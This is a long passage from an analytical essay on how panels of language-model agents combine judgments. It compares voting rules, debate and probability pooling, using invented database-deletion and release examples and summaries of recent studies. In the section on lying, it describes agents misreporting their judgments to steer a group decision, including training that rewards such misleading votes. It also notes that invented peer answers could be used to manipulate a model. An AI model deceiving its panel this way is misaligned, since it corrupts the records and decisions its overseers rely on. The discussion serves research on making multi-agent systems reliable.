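Flint and colleagues cite a study in which groups of three models reached more utilitarian moral verdicts than single models, meaning the groups were more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater benefit to others. This shift could come from persuasion, conformity or the way the system combines the answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the final verdict alone.

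*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* uses a design that helps separate these explanations. Its dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare. Each model first votes in private, then the models take turns explaining, contesting or revising their choices until they agree or none changes position. Comparing the private votes with the final ones shows which models changed position. But each dilemma poses a single question, so this design cannot reveal collective incoherence.

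*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) covers 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, using 11 configurations of leading models. The groups matched human deliberation in procedural qualities such as respect and giving reasons. But discussion only slightly improved their intersubjective consistency, which is roughly the extent to which members who agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. Practical questions accounted for more of the improvement than ethically contested ones.

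That measure compares members with one another but does not test whether the group's answers are consistent with each other. In the release example, all three agents use the same rule to derive their conclusions from the conditions, yet the majority's answers contradict each other.

### Does Arrow's theorem explain unfair negotiations?

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) connects an experiment to social choice theory. Two agents negotiate how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients with different needs and backgrounds. One agent receives documents on an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other has no such guidance, or has instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. They argue for three rounds, each proposing and justifying an allocation,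 and then each submits a final one. Both agents run on open models, Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5.

Chaki and colleagues had a biased agent negotiate with one given ethical guidance. They report that the guided agent partly moderated the biased one, and that negotiation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. They attribute the remaining unfairness to Arrow's theorem and infer from it that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair outcome.

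The experiment does not support that explanation. Arrow's theorem concerns rules for combining rankings, but these agents submit allocations, and the protocol has no rule for combining them. The scores also come from measures that correspond to ethical theories, not from Arrow's conditions on unanimous preferences or the independence of each comparison.

The inference about debate protocols also fails, because Arrow's conditions do not include fairness between patients. A protocol could ignore both agents and always return an allocation that meets a chosen standard of fairness. It would violate Arrow's unanimity condition, because it might overrule a preference that both agents share.

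A simpler explanation is that Chaki and colleagues deliberately chose problems in which no allocation is best by every ethical theory. Any allocation must then fall short by at least one theory, even if a single agent chooses it. The theorem could apply if the theories were treated as voters that rank the allocations. But the measures give numerical scores, and the theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't cover a rule that adds up weighted scores.

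There is still evidence that negotiation can improve on the agents' starting positions. In the deletion example, by contrast, the group approved an action that all its members opposed.

### Whether one model is consistent

An individually aligned agent must have a consistent judgment set, but *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports reasons to doubt that language models reliably have one. The researchers gave nine leading models three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice about whether to take a particular action. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent harm.

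Libert and colleagues set four conditions for a coherent policy. An agent's choices should not change when only the wording changes, should shift in at most one direction as the stakes rise, and should not resemble coin flips. The agent should also never pick an option that everyone involved considers worse. To test the first two conditions, the researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts and at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. No model was coherent in all three jobs.

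The 99-point shift is the largest and isn't typical. The team also measured stability on dilemmas where either choice is defensible, and a model may be more stable when the facts determine the right choice. Libert and colleagues conclude that current agents may not be "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", which is a strong conclusion to draw from three scenarios.

A model can be unstable from one run to the next and still be consistent within each run. It might accept both conditions for a release on Monday and approve the change, then reject one of them on Tuesday and hold the change back, but each day's answers satisfy the company's rule. Libert and colleagues tested stability between runs, whereas the definition of an individually aligned agent concerns the answers an agent gives in the same run. They mention one measure of consistency, by Mazeika and colleagues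 (2025), which counts how often a single model's preferences form a cycle.

Both kinds of inconsistency can affect a group's decisions. If a member accepts "tested" and "authorised" but rejects release, the group's contradiction may just repeat that member's mistake. If a model is consistent in every run but sensitive to wording, copies of it may disagree because their role prompts describe the same case differently, and their majority decisions may then contradict each other.

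### Telling the causes apart

A group decision that breaks the principal's rules can have at least four causes. The system may combine permitted judgments badly, the agents may conform to one another, the system may lose information when it splits a task, or some members may never have been aligned. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell these causes apart. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that outcome measures such as consensus and majority vote can miss sycophancy, domination by one agent and premature agreement.

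A log can separate the causes if it records each agent's private view, formed from the complete file before any contact with the others, and its view when the group decides.

| Cause | Private judgments on the complete file | Judgments when the group decides | What removes the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote aggregation | Consistent and permitted, but different from one another | Unchanged | Letting any one of the agents decide alone |
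| Conformity | Consistent and permitted | Closer to the majority, with no new evidence | Hiding the other agents' answers |
| Lost information | Consistent and permitted | Incomplete, or formed from part of the file | Giving every agent the complete file |
| Members never aligned | Already in breach of the rules | Still in breach | Replacing or retraining the members |

When vote aggregation causes the failure, anyone can reproduce it by recounting the votes in the log. Reproducing a failure from any of the other three causes requires running the models again. To test for conformity, a developer can show an agent an invented list of its peers' answers and see whether its own answer changes. De Marzo and colleagues note that such a list could also be used to manipulate a model when no other agents exist.

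Lost information is the best-documented cause in Shen and colleagues' transcripts, where agents with narrow tasks never considered the ethical constraint. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) tests for lost information with a method from social psychology. Each member receives some shared facts and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. GPT-4.1 and five other models failed at this in ways that resemble the failures of human groups. Agents prompted to cooperate tended to seek agreement instead of information, while agents prompted to contradict one another raised more diverse views but found it harder to agree.

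Shen and colleagues also studied groups that included members that were never aligned. They told some of the agents in their consultancies to ignore ethics, and the organisations' ethics scores fell as the share of such agents rose. Testing each agent separately would have revealed this problem before the group met.

The causes can also occur together. In the news team, the reviewer built a balanced algorithm and later approved a harmful script. Its earlier work suggests that it was aligned, so deference seems the most likely explanation, but it may also have run the existing tests without reading the script closely. There is no record of its judgment when it approved the script, so both explanations remain possible.

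Keeping such a log can change how the agents behave. An agent asked to judge whether a proposal is ethical may start to consider ethics when it otherwise would not have. This is easier to avoid with software agents than with people, because a developer can copy an agent's context, question the copy and let the original continue undisturbed. The log still records only what the agents report, which may not be sincere.

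### A direct test

A direct test needs a few hundred case files with evidence on linked questions, such as those in the release example. The files must be hard enough for models to disagree, and copies of one model may seldom do so. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) compared the written reasoning of three copies of a Qwen model on 100 school mathematics problems and found an average similarity of 0.888, where 1 means identical. The panels should therefore mix different models, although the strongest judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes.

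The test could run as follows.

1. Each model judges every file alone, with the complete evidence and the company's rule. It answers all the questions in one reply, and then again in separate conversations in which it cannot see its other answers. The single reply gives its judgment set, and the separate answers show whether it stays consistent without reminders.
2. A program forms panels of three, sets aside any with an inconsistent member, and takes the majority on each question. It counts how often the majority breaks the company's rule.
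3. The same panels exchange messages and answer again. Any change in the answers that brings no new evidence into the discussion counts as conformity.
4. In a further round, each agent receives only part of the file. Comparing its answers with those from step 1 measures the effect of splitting the task.

As a control, some files should involve only a rule that majority voting cannot break if every member is consistent, such as "if customers have received the change, testers have received it". If a panel appears to break it, either a member was inconsistent or the program misread an answer.

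Repeating step 1 several times would show how often each model returns each judgment set. One can then calculate from those frequencies how many contradictions to expect if the models erred independently. If the models produce far fewer, shared mistakes are hiding the problem. If contradictions disappear after discussion, the panel's answers would still need to be checked, because the panel may have agreed on a wrong one.

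The number of files matters more than the number of panels. Fifteen models can form 455 different panels of three, but every panel judges the same files, so the results are not independent. *SLMJury* combined models this way on a small scale, testing all ten possible juries from its five best judges. If a panel produced no contradictions on 300 randomly chosen files, its true contradiction rate would probably be below 1%.

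Finding unendorsed decisions would take more files. With three independent conditions and a premise-based rule, three agents answering at random give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 equally likely combinations, and only six of them, about 1.2%, follow the pattern of the deletion example.

What an experiment can show also depends on how its files were chosen. Files selected because models disagree about them can show that contradictions occur, but not how common they are. Measuring that requires files drawn at random from the work a company actually gives its agents. Some companies may already have such files. If a company keeps every model judge's answers to a checklist, and a fixed rule connects the items to the verdict, it can count the contradictions in its old records without running the models again.

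## Can a different voting rule or discussion prevent the problem?

A company that finds contradictions in its panel's records can count the votes differently or let the agents discuss a case before they vote. Several voting rules guarantee consistent answers, but each gives up at least one requirement of the impossibility theorems, and different rules can produce different decisions from the same votes.

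The deletion example shows how the rules differ. In it, each of three agents finds that a different condition fails and so wants to keep the database. The table gives the results of six rules on these votes, with a dash where the group has no answer.

| Rule | Backup exists? | No service uses it? | Retention period over? | Delete? | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | yes | Independence, unanimity principle |
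| Conclusion-based | – | – | – | no | Completeness |
| Fixed order, decision first | yes | yes | no | no | Independence |
| More than three quarters of the votes | – | – | – | no | Completeness |
| One deciding model (Agent 1) | no | yes | yes | no | Anonymity |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie | no | Independence |

In *Collective Wisdom*, List compares rules the same way on the votes of an imaginary expert panel, and they give different answers there too. Many rules give internally consistent answers, so consistency alone isn't enough to choose among them.

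### Starting from the reasons or from the decision

Under the premise-based rule, a program counts the votes on each condition and deduces the decision from the majority's answers. The result is consistent as long as those answers are consistent with one another. Endriss and colleagues point out that this holds, whatever consistent answers the agents give, if and only if the conditions alone pass the test for safe majority voting. The test is that no minimal inconsistent set among them has more than two members. The conditions for deletion pass because any combination of answers to them is possible.

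Someone has to decide which propositions count as premises. In List's government example, two-thirds of the members accept that a deficit is affordable, two-thirds accept that an affordable deficit would justify more health spending, and two-thirds reject more health spending. If the members vote on whether a deficit is affordable and whether that would justify more spending, the government spends more. If they vote on the deficit and the spending, the government has to reject the claim that an affordable deficit would justify more spending. If they vote on that claim and the spending, it has to conclude that it cannot afford a deficit. Each choice of premises overrules a different two-thirds majority.

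In the deletion example, the premise-based rule is the only one of the six that leads the group to delete a database every agent wanted to keep. Requiring the group to also follow any unanimous vote on the decision would not fix this, because the group would then have to accept all three conditions and still reject deletion, which is the original contradiction. List notes that on some agendas the impossibility returns if a premise-based rule must also respect unanimous votes on the conclusions.

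The conclusion-based rule counts only the votes on deletion, so the company keeps the database by three votes to none. This rule cannot produce an unendorsed decision, because a majority must back the result. But the group takes no position on the conditions, so nobody can learn from its answer whether to make a backup, shut down a service or wait for the retention period to end. Pettit considered this a serious loss in politics. *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, explains his argument that citizens can contest a decision by attacking its reasons only if the group has publicly adopted some.

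### Voting in a fixed order

The group can also vote on the propositions one at a time, in an order fixed in advance. It adopts the majority's answer on each proposition unless that answer contradicts the earlier answers, in which case it adopts the answer they imply. List calls this a sequential priority rule, and the premise-based rule is the special case in which the premises come first.

The four questions in the deletion example can come in 24 orders. In six of them the deletion question comes last, and the company deletes the database. In the other 18 it keeps the database, and the group rejects whichever condition comes last, although two of the three agents accept it. If the retention period comes last, the group will record that the period is not over, and the legal department may keep the data for years as a result.

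List argues that an order can reflect real differences in standing, as when a court gives constitutional questions priority over questions of ordinary law, but that whoever sets the order can sometimes choose the outcome. Agents that work from a shared record of past decisions follow a rule of this kind even if nobody chose it, taking questions in the order they came up.

A group can derive the order from the votes so that nobody has to choose it. Under the ranked agenda rule, described in Slavkovik's course notes, the group considers propositions in order of majority size, starting with the largest. "Do not delete" has three votes and comes first. The three conditions then tie with two votes each, and the group can accept only two of them, so it still needs a tie-break to choose the reason for keeping the database. Such ties will be common in small panels.

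### Higher thresholds

A group can require more than a simple majority to accept a proposition. If the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, any threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out an inconsistent result. Fewer than n/k of the n agents can then have rejected each accepted proposition, so the rejections across any minimal inconsistent set would add up to less than n, as Nehring and Puppe's inequality requires.

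For the release rule, k is 3, so the threshold must be above two thirds. For the deletion rule, k is 4, because the three conditions and "do not delete" cannot all be true together, but any three of these four propositions can. A checklist of ten conditions has k = 11, so a panel of eleven or fewer agents would have to be unanimous.

A three-quarters threshold also requires three agents to be unanimous. In the deletion example, they all accept "do not delete" but disagree about each condition, so the group keeps the database and leaves the conditions undecided. In the release example, the agents agree on nothing, so the group reaches no decision on any question. The company then needs a default, such as "do not release", which in practice determines the outcome.

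The group can also accept some propositions without accepting what follows from them. Suppose two of five agents accept every condition for deletion, and each of the other three rejects a different one. Each condition passes the three-quarters threshold with four votes out of five. Deletion has two votes and "do not delete" has three, so neither passes. The group accepts that all the conditions hold but not that the company may delete the database. Requiring the group to accept whatever follows from its answers helps little. List reports that on richly connected agendas, the only rules that meet this requirement, decide each proposition separately and respect unanimous votes are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what all the members of some fixed subset accept. List compares high thresholds to the practice of the UN Security Council, where small minorities can block a decision.

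### One deciding model

If one model always decides, the group is as consistent as that model but doesn't use the other agents' work. In the deletion example, the group keeps the database whichever agent decides, but the recorded reason depends on the agent.

A group can have specialists decide one premise each, which List calls the distributed premise-based procedure. This draws on all the agents, but the result depends on who decides what. The company could assign its three conditions to the three agents, one each, in six ways. In two of them, no agent receives the condition it believes to have failed, and the company deletes the database. In the other four, at least one agent does, and the company keeps it. The company would not notice that the assignment made the difference, because it sees only the judgments it asked for.

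### The closest permitted answer

A distance-based rule looks for the permitted judgment set that is closest to what the agents said. The usual measure is the Hamming distance H, the number of questions on which two judgment sets differ. If P is the principal's permissible set, the group adopts the J in P that minimises

H(J, J₁) + … + H(J, Jₙ)

According to List, Pigozzi brought this idea into judgment aggregation from belief merging, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine conflicting bodies of information. In the deletion example, the permissible set has eight members, which fall into four types.

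| Collective judgment set | Changes for each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold, delete | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| One agent's own judgment set | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Only one condition holds, keep | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| No condition holds, keep | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |

Approving the deletion would require six changes, because each of the three agents would have to change its answer on one condition and on the decision. Adopting one agent's own set of answers requires four, because the other two agents would each change their answers on two conditions. All three agents' sets tie at four changes, and all three keep the database, so they differ only in the reason for keeping it.

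In the release example, the tie is more awkward because the tied sets disagree about whether to release the change. Agent 1's set, which releases it, requires changing four judgments, and so does each of the two sets that hold it back. The distance-based rule therefore cannot settle this case, the smallest in which majority voting fails, unless the company adds a tie-breaking rule. When the majority's answers are consistent, the distance-based rule returns them, as Endriss and colleagues note.

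The rule also takes a lot of computation on long agendas. A program can easily score every permitted set when there are only eight, but ten independent conditions give 1,024 sets, twenty give over a million, and fifty give about a million billion. Endriss and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, so a fast general method is unlikely. Solving it takes a series of calls to a program that can solve NP-complete problems. The premise-based rule requires only counting the votes and checking each conclusion against the result.

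Long agendas may still be manageable. The same paper shows how to write the question "is there a permitted set within K changes?" as an integer program, a standard form with good solvers, and Slavkovik notes that many other logic problems are hard to compute in theory but have good optimisation methods. For a checklist of a dozen items, a panel of language models will use far more computing time making its judgments than a program will use comparing the 4,096 possible sets.

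### Which rule is right more often?

If there is a correct answer, the company can compare voting rules by how often they produce it. Suppose three agents each judge each of the three conditions correctly with probability 0.9, and all these judgments are independent. If each agent independently accepts a proposition with probability x, a majority of the three accepts it with probability 3x² − 2x³.

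If all three conditions hold, each one passes its majority vote with probability 3(0.9)² − 2(0.9)³ = 0.972. The premise-based rule approves the deletion when all three pass, which has probability 0.972³, or 91.8%. Under the conclusion-based rule, an agent votes for deletion only if it judges all three conditions correctly, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. A majority votes for deletion with probability 3(0.729)² − 2(0.729)³, or 81.9%.

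If exactly one condition is false, the premise-based rule wrongly approves deletion when all three conditions pass. Each true condition passes with probability 0.972 and the false one with probability 1 − 0.972 = 0.028, so this happens with probability 0.972² × 0.028, or 2.6%. Under the conclusion-based rule, each agent wrongly favours deletion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and a majority does so in 1.9% of cases.

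The table adds two other rules and a panel of weaker agents that judge each condition correctly 70% of the time.

| Rule | All hold, 90% agents: approves | One fails, 90% agents: approves | All hold, 70% agents: approves | One fails, 70% agents: approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 91.8% | 2.6% | 48.2% | 13.3% |
| Conclusion-based | 81.9% | 1.9% | 27.2% | 5.8% |
| One deciding model | 72.9% | 8.1% | 34.3% | 14.7% |
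| All three must favour deletion | 38.7% | 0.05% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

With the better agents, the premise-based rule approves many more of the deletions it should than the conclusion-based rule does, but also slightly more of those it shouldn't. With the weaker agents, the premise-based rule wrongly approves more than one in eight of the deletions it should reject. The conclusion-based rule is more cautious with these agents, but it misses most of the good deletions and approves fewer of them than a single agent would.

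The distance-based rule adds little to this comparison. With three agents, if the company breaks ties in favour of keeping the database, the rule makes the same decision on deletion as the conclusion-based rule. If the company breaks ties in favour of deletion, the rule approves 91.5% of the good cases and differs from the premise-based rule only when no agent favours deletion.

An unendorsed decision can be the correct one. Suppose each condition for deletion has a 50% chance of holding before any agent checks it, each agent is right 90% of the time, and the agents vote as in the deletion table. Two agents accept each condition and one rejects it. Those votes are nine times as likely if the condition holds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) as if it fails (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), so each condition holds with probability 90%. All three hold with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so deletion is probably correct even though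 every agent opposes it.

A 27% chance of destroying data the company needs is still too high for most purposes. The calculation also depends on how often the conditions hold. If each holds in fewer than about 30% of cases, then given the same votes, at least one condition is more likely than not to fail.

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the premise-based and conclusion-based rules in general. An earlier version of the argument considers a university department voting on tenure for a colleague who must be good enough at both teaching and research. The paper distinguishes reaching the right conclusion from reaching it for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake on either premise. The premise-based rule always does at least as well at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If a majority of members is right about both premises,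 then a majority is right about each, but different majorities can be right about each premise without any majority being right about both. When members are right about each premise more than half but less than about 71% of the time, the premise-based rule's advantage grows with the size of the committee, until it almost always reaches the right conclusion for the right reasons and the conclusion-based rule almost never does.

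If only the conclusion matters, the premise-based rule is still better in most cases, but the conclusion-based rule is better if the committee is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates meet the standard. This is because members can reach a correct "no" for the wrong reasons. In the deletion example with one failed condition and agents that judge each condition correctly 90% of the time, the conclusion-based rule keeps the database in 98.1% of cases, but at least two agents judge every condition correctly in only 81.9%. In the other cases where the database is kept, some agents may reject the deletion because they think there is no backup, when the real obstacle is the retention period.

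Which rule makes fewer mistakes also depends on how often the conditions hold. With three 90%-accurate agents, the conclusion-based rule makes fewer mistakes overall when each condition holds in fewer than about 23% of cases. The choice of rule can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, too. If "all conditions hold" and "exactly one fails" are equally common, the premise-based rule avoids about twelve or thirteen missed deletions for every extra wrong deletion it makes. A company that would regret a wrong deletion more than thirteen times as much as a missed one should prefer the conclusion-based rule.

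All of these figures assume that the agents make errors independently. Under that assumption, a single model would need to be right about each condition 97.2% of the time to match the premise-based panel of three agents with 90% accuracy. In the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, the models often made the same mistakes, and the best model beat the majority even though its accuracy was well below 97.2%.

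### Numbers instead of yes or no

Agents often return estimates, and a panel's combined estimates can also be inconsistent. Suppose three agents estimate a project's income, cost and profit. Agent 1 reports 10, 6 and 4, Agent 2 reports 8, 7 and 1, and Agent 3 reports 12, 11 and 1. The medians (middle values) are 10 for income, 7 for cost and 1 for profit, but an income of 10 and a cost of 7 imply a profit of 3. Averages would be consistent here, but they can be inconsistent when the quantities are related by multiplication, as in "income is price times quantity".

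Dietrich and List's *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026) extends judgment aggregation to questions of this kind. The median is the natural counterpart of majority voting, since the median of an odd number of yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, is the majority's answer. Dietrich and List examine whether methods such as the average and the median give consistent results, resist strategic voting and find the truth, and they conclude that the median performs reasonably well, though imperfectly. According to *How groups make good decisions* (2026), an account of the paper by LMU, List's university, the median is robust to outliers and hard to manipulate, and it becomes more accurate as the group grows if the members are competent and independent. The account adds that a group answering connected questions often cannot have consistency, accuracy and protection against manipulation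 all at once.

One remedy that Dietrich and List discuss resembles the premise-based rule. The group settles the key questions first and infers the rest. In the example, it would take the median estimates of income and cost and deduce a profit of 3, which no agent estimated.

### Lying, and choosing the questions

According to List, the only rules that protect a group against lying are those that decide each question separately and never count extra support for a proposition against it. Under any other rule, including the premise-based, fixed-order and distance-based rules, an agent can sometimes bring the group's answer on a question into line with its own by misreporting its judgments. Requiring a high threshold, letting one model decide, or voting only on the conclusion gives agents no such opportunity.

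In the deletion example, any of the three agents can tell a single lie to stop the premise-based rule from approving the deletion. If Agent 1 falsely reports that a service is using the database, the company's records will contain a service that does not exist.

List illustrates the problem with a historical case that Jon Elster reported. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether the new parliament should have two chambers. The reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, which they did not want. The moderates and radicals both wanted stability, but the moderates thought two chambers would provide it and the radicals thought they would undermine it. The three camps were roughly equal in size, so about two thirds of the Assembly wanted stability and about two thirds thought two chambers would bring it, but the reactionaries and radicals, also about two thirds,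 opposed the measure. The Assembly voted only on the measure and rejected it.

If the Assembly had voted separately on whether it wanted a stable regime and whether two chambers would stabilise it, honest votes would have led to two chambers. But the reactionaries could have prevented this by claiming that two chambers would not stabilise the regime, and the radicals by claiming not to want stability. A vote on reasons would therefore not have guaranteed that the Assembly learned its members' real reasons.

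Endriss and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent can gain by lying under the premise-based rule, if the agent wants the group's answers to match its own on as many questions as possible. They warn against relying on such results for protection in practice. The problem becomes hard only as the agenda grows, and an agent facing three conditions can try all eight judgment sets. Having agents report probabilities would not remove the opportunity to gain by lying either. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) gives a similar negative result for rules that combine probabilities.

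Agents are more likely to lie when they serve different principals, each of whom may tell its own agent to secure a particular outcome. They are also more likely to lie if a developer trains them by rewarding each agent when the group's decision matches its own recommendation, because a misleading vote that produces the match earns the same reward as an honest one.

Whoever writes the questions can influence the result without any agent lying. Suppose the company in the deletion example asks one question, "Is the database free of both technical and legal obstacles?", instead of asking separately whether no service uses it and whether the retention period is over. Agent 1 answers yes, and Agents 2 and 3 answer no, so the group rejects the merged condition. The premise-based rule then keeps the database, which it would have deleted if the questions had been separate. Merging all three conditions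 turns the premise-based rule into the conclusion-based rule.

The distance-based rule can be manipulated in the same way, because it counts the questions on which answers differ. In the release example, releasing and holding back tie. If the checklist asks about each condition twice in different words, release wins, because it requires changing six judgments while holding back requires seven. If the checklist instead lists the decision twice, for instance as "release the change" and "announce the release", holding back wins with five changes to six. A language model that drafts the checklist for a panel therefore has some power over the decision, even if it has no vote.

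### Letting the agents talk first

Committees usually discuss a question before they vote on it. Three people who each opposed a deletion for a different reason would probably compare their reasons, and the contradiction might disappear before the vote. Defenders of deliberation can fairly object that the theorems only cover groups that add up opinions without discussing them. Discussion gives up universal domain, the requirement that a voting rule work for every possible combination of judgments, because the rule only has to work for the combinations that remain after the agents have talked.

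The agents can avoid the problem without agreeing. List found that it is enough if they can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. List calls this unidimensional alignment. For example, five agents judging the database could be ordered as follows.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
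| Backup exists? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No service uses it? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Retention period over? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Delete? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

With an odd number of agents, the majority's judgments always match those of the middle agent, here Agent 3. A majority that starts from one end of the line must include the middle agent, so no proposition can win without that agent's vote. If the middle agent is consistent, the group is too. The middle agent also supports the group's decision, so neither collective incoherence nor an unendorsed decision can occur. A different agent may be in the middle in the next case, so the middle agent is not a dictator.

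Agents form such a line if they agree on which conditions have the best evidence and differ only in how much proof they demand. In the table, all five regard the backup as the best documented condition and the retention period as the worst. Copies of one model might produce this pattern if they have the same file but different instructions on how strict to be.

The three agents in the original deletion example cannot be arranged in a line. An agent that is alone in its answer to some question must be at one end, and each of the three is alone on one condition, but a line has only two ends. Any three agents' judgments fit on a line unless each agent is alone on at least one question. A company can apply this test to its records from before and after the agents talk.

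Majority voting is also guaranteed to be consistent under a weaker condition than the line, which is that every minimal inconsistent set contains two propositions that no agent accepts together. Those two propositions can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one agent, who would have to accept both. In the deletion example, the agents would meet this condition if none of them believed both that a backup exists and that no service uses the database.

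Discussion that settles only some disagreements may not remove the contradiction. Suppose Agent 2 shows Agent 1 the backup, and Agent 1, which had no other doubts, now favours deletion. All three agents accept that a backup exists, and majorities still accept the other two conditions, but two of the three agents still oppose deletion. The group's judgments are therefore still inconsistent, although deletion would now have Agent 1's endorsement. The contradiction goes away only when the agents also settle one of the remaining disputes, and the decision depends on how they settle it. The majority will favour deleting the database if Agent 2 becomes convinced that no service uses it, but keeping it if Agent 3 convinces Agent 1 that the retention period is still running.

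Theorists of deliberative democracy have long suggested that discussion gives people a shared view of what a dispute is about, even if they still disagree. List mentions some empirical support for this in groups of citizens, from work with Robert Luskin and others, but warns that in many groups the disagreement will be too deep for discussion to align the members' views.

### Debate and voting among language models

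The experiments on language models give only modest support to discussion as a remedy. Flechtner's experiment came closest to testing the idea. Its groups became slightly more intersubjectively consistent after discussion, which is some evidence of the shared understanding of the question that List's condition would need. But Flechtner did not test whether the members' judgments could be ordered along a single line, and a small average improvement may leave many individual cases without such an order.

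Debate also rarely replaces the final step of combining the answers, as Tillmann's 2025 review showed. It changes the judgments that go into that step, but not the rule for combining them. If a system asks only for a final answer, the agents may agree on it without noticing that they disagree about every reason.

Whether discussion improves the agents' views depends on what they tell each other. If only one agent saw a payroll program using the database and it tells the others, they should change their minds. No way of counting votes could give them that information. But language models don't do this reliably. Groups in the 2025 hidden-profile experiments failed to pool such facts, and in *SLMJury* (2026) a correct judge could give way to a confident one that was wrong.

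Conformity, like shared errors, can remove a contradiction while making the panel less accurate. If all three agents repeat the judgments of whichever one speaks first, the panel is only as accurate as that agent. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention a related result that a majority of human voters remains more trustworthy than a single voter as long as the influence of opinion leaders is not overwhelming.

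A developer can limit this loss by collecting every agent's judgments on all the conditions before any discussion. If the majority's answers are consistent, the panel can stop there, since discussion would risk conformity with no contradiction to remove. If they are inconsistent, the agents can exchange evidence on the conditions that divide them, without seeing how the others voted, and then judge again. This takes extra computation only when the majority's answers are inconsistent, but it misses cases where the agents make the same mistake and their answers are still consistent.

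## Does it help if agents report probabilities instead of yes or no?

A yes-or-no vote treats an agent that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. If agents report probabilities instead, the group can combine them into one collective probability for each proposition, which is called opinion pooling. The simplest method is averaging, and if each agent's probabilities are consistent, the averages are too. But the group can still contradict itself when it converts those averages into yes-or-no answers, and acting on the averages can still lead it to do something that every member opposes.

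### Averaging

Linear opinion pooling takes a weighted average. If agents 1 to n have the probability functions P₁ to Pₙ, the group's probability for a proposition A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the three reviewers in the release example give a condition 90% where they previously answered yes and 10% where they answered no. Each reviewer regards the two conditions as independent, so it multiplies its two probabilities to find how likely it is that the company may release the change.

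| | Tested | Authorised | Both (release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Agent 2 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Agent 3 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 33% |

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The main law is that if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Averaging preserves it:

P(A or B) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(A or B) = Σ wᵢ[Pᵢ(A) + Pᵢ(B)] = P(A) + P(B)

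Averages also stay between 0 and 1, and if every agent gives a proposition 100%, so does the average. The bottom row is therefore coherent, meaning the group can hold all three probabilities at once. Medians can be incoherent. The medians in the table are 90%, 90% and 9%, but if each condition has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold must be at least 80%.

When agents answer yes or no, the only rules that decide each question separately and respect unanimity are, on many agendas, dictatorships. Many more rules meet these two requirements when agents report probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review a theorem from the early 1980s that, with at least three possible states of the world, the rules that meet both requirements are exactly the linear pools, which take a weighted average of the agents' probabilities. A dictatorship is the special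 case in which one agent has all the weight.

However, an agent's weight must be the same for every proposition. Suppose a company lets a testing specialist set the probability of "tested" and another agent set the probability of "tested and authorised". If the first reports 30% and the second 60%, the group assigns a higher probability to both conditions being met than to one of them being met.

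Some AI systems already pool probabilities. *CUSP* (2026) gives equal weight to several models that answer questions about images, and selects the answer with the highest average probability. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), each model bets on its own forecast, and forecasts with larger bets get more weight.

Language models may report incoherent probabilities, and their average can then be incoherent too. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes how to fix this by choosing the coherent probabilities closest to all the reports, an approach similar to the distance-based voting rule. The probabilities should also be calibrated, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile the probabilities of several models but leaves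 calibration to other techniques.

### Turning probabilities back into answers

A release system must eventually decide yes or no, and the obvious method is to accept any proposition whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the group in the table accepts "tested" and "authorised" but rejects release, which is the original contradiction.

A single agent can produce the same contradiction. If it assigns 70% to each of two independent conditions, it assigns 49% to both together, so under the same threshold it would accept each condition and reject release. Its probabilities are coherent, and the contradiction comes from rounding them to yes or no.

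A threshold high enough to prevent contradictions in voting also prevents them when agents report probabilities. For the release rule, the threshold must be above two thirds. The group in the table would then accept only "do not release", at 67%, and take no position on either condition.

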